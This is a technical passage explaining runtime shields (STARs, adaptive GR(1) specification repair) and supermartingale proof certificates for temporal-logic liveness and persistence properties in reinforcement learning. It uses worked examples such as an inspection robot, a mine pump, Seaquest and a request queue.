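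The second failure is easier to prevent than the first, because the shield only has to block one action to keep the robot out of the closed room. To get the robot moving, the shield must sometimes force an action even though every alternative is still harmless, and it must determine when to do so.

### STARs: a shield with a counter

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) bases that decision on counting. Its shields, called STARs (strategy-template-based adaptive runtime shields), work with any policy that gives a probability for each action, and they leave the policy unchanged. They require the graph of the MDP, which records the possible transitions but not their probabilities.

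Before the run, an algorithm combines this graph with an automaton for the formula and computes a strategy template. The template consists of three kinds of rule:

- The agent must never take an **unsafe** action.
- It may take a **co-live** action only finitely often.
- If it is infinitely often in a state where a **live group** of actions applies, it must take an action from that group infinitely often.

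Every policy that follows the template satisfies the formula from any state where satisfaction is possible. For a single GF or FG condition, the computation takes polynomial time.

During the run, the shield adjusts the policy's probabilities at each step:

1. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero.
2. From each co-live action, it subtracts γ times the number of times the agent has taken that action.
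3. To each action in a live group, it adds γ times the number of visits to the group's states since the agent last took an action from the group.
4. It rescales the results to add up to 1, removes any action at or below a small threshold θ, rescales again and draws an action.

The number γ is the enforcement parameter. A larger γ makes the shield interfere sooner.

For GF i, which Anand and colleagues call a Büchi objective, "drive towards the site" can form a live group in each corridor cell. Suppose the learned policy chooses this action with probability 0.01 and otherwise drives towards the charger. With γ = 0.1, the shield raises the probability from 1% on the first visit to the cell to 10% on the second and 17.5% on the third. By the fifth visit, the robot has more likely than not driven towards the site at least once, which would take 69 visits without the shield. At θ = 0.05, the shield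 removes the alternative after 188 visits without such a move. Once the robot makes the move, the counter returns to zero and starts rising again. The robot therefore drives towards the site infinitely often from every cell it visits infinitely often, so it keeps reaching the site.

FG c is a co-Büchi objective, and here leaving the charger is a co-live action. Suppose the policy leaves with probability 50% each time it could stay. With γ = 0.1, the shield lowers that probability after each departure, to 44% after one, 38% after two and 0 after five. The count of departures never resets, so the robot leaves its charger at most five times. The shield for GF i must keep intervening forever, while the one for FG c eventually blocks an exit permanently.

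Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded policy satisfies the formula almost surely from every state where some policy can. This holds for any positive γ, and an operator may change γ during the run, for example to send the robot to its charger sooner when the battery is low. A stricter version treats random outcomes as moves by an opponent and guarantees that every run satisfies the formula. The robot cannot have this guarantee on the wet floor, where each move fails with probability 0.05, because an opponent could make every move fail.

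The shield doesn't need the transition probabilities because, in a finite MDP, almost-sure satisfaction depends only on which transitions are possible. But it does need a complete list of those transitions. If the graph omits a one-in-a-million slip into the pit, the template's unsafe actions don't include the one that causes the slip, and the proof no longer applies. STARs also don't resolve the conflict between safety and liveness. If each trip to the site has a 0.001 chance of the hazard, no state allows almost-sure success, so the guarantee covers no states.

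### What FactoryBot measures

Anand and colleagues tested STARs on FactoryBot, a simulated robot in 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. They trained a policy to maximise the average reward, with no information about a region it had to keep visiting. They then ran the policy with the shield for 100,000 steps and counted its visits to that region. For comparison, they made the same policy act more randomly.

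They report the results only as plots. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often than the randomised one, whose visit frequency stayed very low. A higher γ brought more visits and less reward, and the loss was steeper in the 189 grids where the region was far from the reward than in the 194 where it was close. They didn't compare STARs with the most similar shields because those were not available.

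In FactoryBot, the shield makes the visits frequent, which GF doesn't require but a user usually wants. The experiment doesn't test whether the shield makes GF true. Anand and colleagues point out that a policy that gives every action a positive probability already satisfies GF almost surely when the robot can reach every cell from every other. The corridor robot that tosses a coin is one example.

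They also prove that in such environments a small enough γ keeps the average reward as close as desired to that of the original policy, provided the goal has the form GF. The result doesn't extend to FG goals in general. For example, an agent that earned its reward by leaving the charger loses that reward if a shield stops it from leaving.

In a second experiment, a simulated lunar lander had learned to land safely anywhere, and the shield had to make it land on the landing pad. Anand and colleagues provide recordings but no success rates.

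### Stating what the environment must do

STARs can adapt to some changes during a run. If a motor fails, the shield can treat the affected action as unsafe. An operator can also add a new goal by combining its template with the existing one. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes the specification itself when the environment breaks an assumption.

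Their specifications belong to a fragment of LTL called GR(1), for "generalized reactivity of rank 1". Apart from conditions on the starting state, a GR(1) formula looks like this:

(G A ∧ GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (G S ∧ GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ)

The left side lists assumptions about the environment. A is a rule the environment obeys at every step, and each a is something it keeps doing. The right side lists the agent's guarantees, a safety rule S and the goals g it must keep achieving. An algorithm can construct a controller for such a formula in polynomial time, whereas constructing one for full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

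One test case is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and stay off after methane, because pumping could then cause an explosion. The original model assumes that high water and methane never occur together, and that two steps of pumping clear the water.

Georgescu and colleagues add the goal that the high water must always eventually clear. The algorithm then reports that no controller exists, because methane might stay in the mine forever, in which case the pump could never run. They therefore add a GF assumption that the mine is infinitely often free of methane for two steps in a row, which makes the goal achievable. A designer who wrote only GF "water clear" might never have noticed that the goal depends on the methane.

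The shield permits every action that keeps the agent in the winning region, the set of states from which it can still meet all its guarantees if the assumptions hold. It would therefore keep the inspection robot out of the room with the one-way door, but it wouldn't make the robot leave its charger. Georgescu and colleagues say that their shield keeps liveness achievable without enforcing it.

### Repairing a broken specification

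As with the vessel's wind limit, if an assumption is broken, the formula is true whatever the agent does, so the shield no longer guarantees anything. When high water and methane occur together, the old rules require the pump to be both on and off at the next step.

A checker watches for such violations. When it finds one, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

1. A logic-based learning program weakens the assumptions until they permit what has just happened. In the mine, it drops the claim that high water and methane never coincide.
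2. A synthesis program checks whether a controller can still meet all the guarantees.
3. If not, it produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses this counterexample to weaken the guarantees, and repeats the process if necessary. In the mine, the pump now has to run only after high water without methane.
4. The synthesis program builds a new shield, and the agent continues.

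Like any monitor, the checker can detect a broken G assumption but not a broken GF one. Georgescu and colleagues suggest a warning when the two methane-free steps haven't occurred for a long time, but the warning doesn't by itself start a repair. The goal of clearing the water could therefore be impossible to meet without anyone finding out for certain.

In the mine experiment, agents trained for 200,000 steps under the original assumption and were then tested in an environment that violated it. The learning agents in the first three rows of the table use DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are standard safe-learning methods that put constraints into training instead of blocking actions.

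| Controller | Reward after the change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| DQN with the original shield | −747 | 0% |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The original shield in this table lets the agent's action through when the shield's rules contradict each other. The adaptive shield earned almost the same reward but overrode the agent on 19% of steps, compared with 40% for the original. The fixed controller was equally compliant but earned much less, because it follows a single strategy and can't shift pumping to cheaper times.

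The other experiment used the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. After training, the researchers made oxygen drain twice as fast once it fell to 48 units. The agent with the adaptive shield never ran out and scored 59 on average. An agent whose shield already contained the repaired rules scored 76, a difference well within the spread between training runs. The original shield failed in every test. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also avoided running out of oxygen, but scored only 20 and 22 because they had learned to play very cautiously.

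In the mine, success means obeying the two repaired pump rules, and in *Seaquest* it means having oxygen left. Neither success rate includes liveness, so the experiments support the claim that repair preserves safety after a change of this kind but don't show how often the agents achieved their recurring goals.

### When the repair gives up a goal

The repair weakens a guarantee only when no controller can meet all the guarantees under the new assumptions. This happened in *Seaquest* when oxygen drained faster and the submarine could no longer reach some depths and return in time. According to the repair log, the program removed two goals of the form GF "rescue", one for each of two groups of divers, and left the oxygen rule unchanged. The submarine could therefore have achieved its 100% success rate while leaving those divers behind.

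The designer has to choose which guarantee to weaken, because the formula doesn't specify which violation would be worse. In the mine, weakening either the rule about high water or the rule about methane would allow a controller to exist. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the high-water rule because they judged an explosion to be worse than a flood.

The repair runs without human approval. This seems reasonable when it changes an assumption but leaves every guarantee intact, since the agent's duties stay the same. But removing a liveness goal changes what the system is for, so that decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the mission, such as the mine's operator or the head of a rescue team. The engineer who maintains the shield can use the human-readable repair log to help explain why the goal has become impossible, but may not be entitled to drop a goal such as going back for the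 divers.

The program can't always ask for approval first, because a submarine keeps using oxygen while it waits. The responsible person could instead decide in advance which goals the program may suspend and in what order, then review each suspension afterwards. That person also has to consider restoring the goal, because each repair can only weaken the specification. If the oxygen fault turns out to be temporary, the two rescue goals stay deleted until somebody puts them back.

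## How can a policy be proved to satisfy it?

When a designer knows every transition probability of a finite MDP, a model checker such as PRISM can calculate the probability that a policy satisfies the formula. A finite-memory policy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, and the model checker solves linear equations for the probability of reaching an end component in which the policy satisfies the formula.

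This method doesn't carry over to infinitely many states. Suppose a queue of inspection requests has no maximum length, and at each step it grows by 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise shrinks by 1, or stays at 0 if it is already empty. The queue almost surely empties infinitely often. If the two probabilities are swapped, the possible transitions stay the same, but the queue almost surely grows without limit and is empty only finitely often. In a finite chain, changing the sizes of the nonzero probabilities never changes whether a state is almost surely visited infinitely often, as long as they stay nonzero.

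### One function for GF

Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2016), in *Deductive Proofs of Almost Sure Persistence and Recurrence Properties*, prove GF p for infinite models with a function V that gives each state a number. V must never be negative, and it must meet two conditions:

- Where p is false, the expected value of V at the next step is lower than its current value by at least a fixed amount c > 0.
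- Where p is true, V may rise, but its expected rise is at most a fixed amount H.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. V behaves like one while p is false, so such functions are called supermartingale certificates.

The conditions force infinitely many returns:

1. Suppose p is false and V has the value v. V loses at least c per step on average and can't go below 0, so the expected wait until p is true is at most v/c.
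2. A wait with a finite average is almost surely finite, so the run reaches p with probability one from every state.
3. When the run leaves p, it enters a state where V is again some finite number, and the same argument applies. It therefore almost surely returns after every departure.

The returns are guaranteed even without the limit H, but H limits the expected time between them. From a state where p is true and V has the value v, the expected time to the next return is at most 1 + (v + H)/c.

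For the queue, let p mean "empty" and let V(x) = x, the length of the queue. The expected change in V per step is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 when the queue isn't empty and +0.4 when it is. So c = 0.2 and H = 0.4, which proves "empty infinitely often". A queue of 50 requests takes at most 250 steps on average to clear, and an empty queue is empty again after at most 3 steps on average. These bounds are exact because the expected change is the same at every length above 0.

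### Why FG needs more

Now let p mean "the queue holds at most 100 requests". Then FG p has probability 0. Each time the queue is empty, it has a chance of about 3 in 10^19 of growing past 100 before it empties again. The queue empties infinitely often, and these chances are independent, so it almost surely exceeds 100 infinitely often. In the long run, it has length n for a fraction (1/3)(2/3)^n of the time, so it exceeds 100 for a fraction (2/3)^101, or about 1.6 in 10^18. Starting from empty, it takes an average of about 9 × 10^18 steps to first exceed 100, or about 290 million years at a thousand steps per second.

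The certificate for GF can't rule such departures out, because V is free to rise again whenever p is true. Chakarov and colleagues therefore use a stricter rule for FG p:

| | Certificate for GF p | Certificate for FG p |
|---|---|---|
| Where p is false | V falls by at least c in expectation | V falls by at least c in expectation |
| Where p is true | V may rise by up to H in expectation | V may not rise in expectation |
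| What V/c bounds | expected wait for the next visit | expected number of failures in the whole run |

The last row shows why the stricter rule works. V falls by at least c on average at every step where p is false, and it never rises on average at any other step. Because V is never negative, the expected number of steps where p is false is at most V's starting value divided by c, so there are almost surely only finitely many. V(x) = x fails this test for the queue because it rises by 0.4 on average at length 0. No other function could pass, since the statement it would prove is false.

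FG is easier to prove where the noise shrinks near the goal, because the noise then can't keep pushing the state back out. In one example, a number x becomes 0.1(1 + w)x at each step, where w is random with mean 0 and variance 1, so the random part shrinks along with x. The expected value of x² falls to 2% of its previous value at each step, so V = x² proves that x eventually stays within 0.1 of zero.

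Chakarov and colleagues also show how the amount of noise can decide which formula holds. They model the temperatures of two heated rooms, x₁ and x₂, and use the same function in two cases:

V = (x₁ − 18.3)² + (x₂ − 18.8)²

If random disturbances never exceed 0.01 °C per step, V proves FG, with one room eventually staying between 17.8 and 18.7 °C and the other between 18.4 and 19.3 °C. With normally distributed disturbances of variance 0.25, FG no longer holds, and V proves only that the temperatures keep returning to a wider region. Outside that region, V is guaranteed to fall by only 0.00006 per step on average. When both rooms are at 15 °C, V is about 25, so the guaranteed upper bound on the expected time to reach the region is about 420,000 steps.

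### Falling on average isn't enough

A proof of FG can go wrong if V has no lower bound. Chakarov and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk called Moonwalk. From −n, the walk jumps to 0 with probability 0.5/(n + 1) and otherwise steps down to −(n + 1). Its expected change is −0.5 at every position below 0, yet for any negative level, the probability that the walk eventually stays below that level is 0. The jump probabilities have an infinite sum, like the failure rate 0.1/(t + 1) earlier, so the walk almost surely jumps back to 0 infinitely often.

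One remedy is to require that V changes by at most a fixed amount per step. This excludes Moonwalk, where the jumps get longer as the walk descends, but it also excludes some systems for which FG is true. For example, if the jump probability is 0.5/(n + 1)² instead, the walk almost surely jumps only finitely often, but the length of its jumps is still unbounded.

Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016), in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, prove FG p with two functions whose change per step is bounded. A *ranking* supermartingale shows that the run keeps reaching some region well inside p. Outside that region, the function is never negative and falls by a fixed amount in expectation at each step. A *repulsing* supermartingale shows that the run tends to stay away from the states where p is false. This function is zero or positive in those states, negative deep inside p,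 and falls by a fixed amount in expectation at each step wherever p is true. A run that starts deep inside p therefore tends to move further in, and it has probability at least q of never leaving p, for some fixed q > 0.

If the run leaves, the ranking function ensures that it returns to the inner region, where it again has probability at least q of never leaving. The probability of leaving n times after reaching the inner region is therefore at most (1 − q)^n, which tends to zero, so the run almost surely leaves only finitely many times.

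This argument works if the robot can carry out inspections in advance, so that x goes below 0 when the robot has done more inspections than people have requested. With no floor at 0, x changes by −0.2 on average at every value. The function x − 101 is zero or positive exactly when x exceeds 100, and it falls on average everywhere, so it is a repulsing supermartingale. The function x − 50 is a ranking supermartingale for reaching 50 or below. From 50, the chance of ever exceeding 100 is (2/3)^51, about one in a billion, and it is smaller still from lower values. FG "at most 100" therefore has probability 1. The ordinary queue lacks this property because the floor at 0 stops x from getting any further away from 100.

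### Probabilities below one

The proofs so far establish only that a formula holds almost surely, which is too much to ask if the robot might fall into a pit at the start. Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, prove lower bounds such as 0.9, and they do so for every LTL formula. They first combine the system with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which turns the formula into a requirement to visit accepting states infinitely often. The proof then uses two functions:

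- The **safety certificate** is a repulsing supermartingale. It limits the probability that the run ever leaves a chosen set of states.
- The **liveness certificate** shows that a run almost surely either visits accepting states infinitely often or leaves the set.

If the run stays in the set with probability at least 0.9, it satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.9. Both functions must assume that the automaton makes the same choices, so for FG p the proof must include a rule for when the automaton jumps.

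The safety bound has a simple form. Let η be the starting value of the safety certificate, which is negative, and let ε be its expected fall per step. Let M be the width of the interval that contains every possible one-step change. The probability of staying in the set forever is at least

1 − exp(8εη/M²)

Henzinger and colleagues' running example is a walk that starts between 2 and 3 and moves at each step by a random amount between −2 and 1, with all amounts equally likely. If the walk passes 100, it freezes there. The task is GF (x ≤ 0). A possible safety certificate is x − 100, for which η is at most −97, ε is 0.5 and M is 3. The exponent is 8 × 0.5 × (−97)/9, or about −43, so the chance of freezing is at most 2 in 10^19. As long as the walk doesn't freeze, it drifts down by 0.5 per step on average and keeps reaching values of 0 or less.

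The formula is less precise when the walk starts close to the danger. From 97, the same certificate guarantees a satisfaction probability of only 74%, although the true probability is above 99%. The formula uses only the average fall and the range of each step, and a calculation that used the whole distribution of steps would be more precise.

Bounds from repulsing supermartingales can be much looser than this. Chatterjee and colleagues study a program with two variables, x and y. y tends to fall, which brings the program closer to ending, while x tends to rise, away from a trap at 0. They bound the probability of reaching the trap at 2.4 × 10^−11 from x = 1,000 and y = 10, and at 1.9% from x = 400 and y = 50. But x rises three times as often as it falls, so the true probability of ever reaching 0 from x = 400 is at most (1/3)^400, which is below 10^−190.

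To find certificates automatically, the designer fixes a form for the functions, such as polynomials of a given degree, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy all the inequalities. This took less than 10 seconds for each persistence example in Chakarov and colleagues' main text. Henzinger and colleagues' method can also search for a controller and its certificate together. They tried their prototype on random walks with a range of LTL specifications, including some that earlier certificates could not handle. Random walks are a modest test, and the solver would have to find far more coefficients for a robot with many state variables.

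If the solver finds no certificate, the formula may still be true. For systems without randomness, *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) addresses this by using several functions together instead of one. It shows that several polynomials of a given degree can form a certificate when no single polynomial of that degree does.

### Does every true statement have a certificate?

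A proof rule is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. The rules from 2016 are sound but not complete, even when V can take any form.

Suppose the queue grows or shrinks with probability 0.5 each. Like the robot that steps at random on an endless line, it almost surely keeps returning to 0, but the expected wait is infinite. A certificate for GF would imply a finite expected wait, so no such certificate exists. In *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, Kura and Unno (2025) organise their certificates by whether the expected waits are finite. Some are complete for properties whose expected waits are finite. For the rest, they also propose certificates whose values are probability distributions instead of numbers.

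Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) point out that certificates whose values are arbitrary distributions are hard to construct automatically. They give the first complete rules for all of LTL that use ordinary numbers instead. Their main example is a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, but while in debt wins each bet with probability only (1 − ε)/2. They ask whether the gambler eventually stays in debt forever.

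The gambler almost surely ends up in debt forever. A fair game takes the gambler into debt with probability one, and from a debt of $1 the chance of ever getting out is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.2 this is two thirds, so each fall into debt has at least a one in three chance of being permanent. But the expected time before the first debt is infinite, so the expected number of steps spent out of debt is infinite too. The simple rule for FG can't prove the result, because a certificate would imply that this number is finite.

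Abate and Ichtchenko's method proves the two parts of this argument separately. The first part is that the run almost surely reaches a suitable region, and the second is that it may then stay there forever. For the first part, they use existing rules that remain complete even when the expected time to reach the region is infinite.

These proof rules are complete for systems with countably many states, such as queues and gambling games, when the formula holds almost surely. For probabilities below one, they are complete up to any chosen error. If the true probability is 0.9, a certificate exists for 0.899 and for 0.8999, but perhaps not for 0.9 itself. The argument can be split the same way for continuous states, such as positions and temperatures, but the completeness result for the final certificates doesn't carry over. Even when a certificate exists, a solver that searches only low-degree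 polynomials may miss it, because the certificate may not be a low-degree polynomial.

### Value functions as certificates

A reinforcement learning algorithm often already estimates a function of the state, namely the expected discounted reward under its policy. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that this value function can serve as a certificate under suitable conditions. For GF p, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step where p is true and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ, the value U(s) of a state s is at most 1/(1 − γ). The certificate is the shortfall from this maximum:

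W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − U(s)

W is never negative. Where p is false, the agent earns nothing now, so the expected value at the next step is U(s)/γ. This is higher than U(s) because future reward is one step closer, so W falls by U(s)(1 − γ)/γ in expectation.

The proof requires the fall in W to stay above some fixed positive amount, which Abate and colleagues ensure by assuming an upper limit on the expected wait for p. The infinite queue has no such limit, since the expected wait from length x is 5x steps. With a reward for being empty, the queue's value tends to zero as its length grows, and so does the fall in W. The value function therefore isn't a certificate for this queue, although V(x) = x is.

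If the queue instead turns away new requests once it holds 100, W works for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. In practice, though, the expected fall from a full queue at γ = 0.9 is below 10^−13, which is hard to distinguish from rounding error. At γ = 0.999, it is about 0.2. An error of e in the estimated values can reduce the fall by up to 2e, so at γ = 0.999 the estimates must be accurate to within about 0.1, on values that range from about 200 to 340.

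For FG p, the reward goes to states from which the policy is certain to keep p true forever, so the designer has to know which states those are. The robot that works in advance has no such states, because x can exceed 100 again from any value, however unlikely this becomes. The ranking and repulsing functions can prove FG "at most 100" for that robot, but this reward can't. Abate and colleagues also offer a reward that depends only on the specification.

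Abate and colleagues tested both rewards on a random grid world with specifications from every class of Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. They calculated the value functions exactly from the known model, checked the certificate conditions and confirmed the satisfaction probabilities with PRISM. The experiments support the theorems on finite models, where PRISM already gives the answer. They don't test value functions that an agent learned from experience, or continuous environments, where the method would be most useful. A learned value function would also need a separate check of its expected change in every relevant state, which requires a model.

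### What the proofs assume about the model and the labels

A proof using any of these certificates is about a model, and it applies to the real system only as far as the model does. The expected change in V depends on the model's transition probabilities, or on its equations of motion and noise distribution. Some errors in these are harmless. For example, V(x) = x proves that the queue keeps emptying for any arrival probability below 0.5, as long as the queue shrinks by one whenever nothing arrives. If the designer knows only that the probability is at most 0.45, V still falls by at least 0.1 per step on average.

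FG proofs usually tolerate less error. In the heated rooms, the FG proof assumed that disturbances never exceed 0.01 °C. Larger disturbances, such as somebody opening a window, could repeatedly push the temperature out of its range, even if they were rare.

The inequalities must also hold in every state the system can reach, not just those the designer had in mind. In the room example, Chakarov and colleagues check them for temperatures from 6 to 33 °C. Normally distributed disturbances are unbounded, so a run of that model would almost surely leave this range eventually. The GF proof therefore needs either a guarantee that the temperatures stay in the range or a further argument about what happens outside it.

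Most of these models also apply the same random rule at every step, with noise independent of the past. If faults come in bursts, the state must record whether a burst is under way. The policy must also stay fixed. If the agent keeps learning after the proof, or a shield changes its actions, the resulting process is different and needs its own certificate.

Finally, the proofs assume a labelling function that determines from the state alone which propositions are true. Henzinger and colleagues define each proposition by an inequality in the state variables, such as x ≤ 0. For the inspection robot, c ("at the charger") might mean that the robot is within 2 centimetres of the charger. If the charging contacts only touch within 1 centimetre, a robot with a valid certificate for GF c may never charge. If the designer instead defines c by the output of a contact switch, the certificate proves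 only that the output will indicate contact infinitely often.
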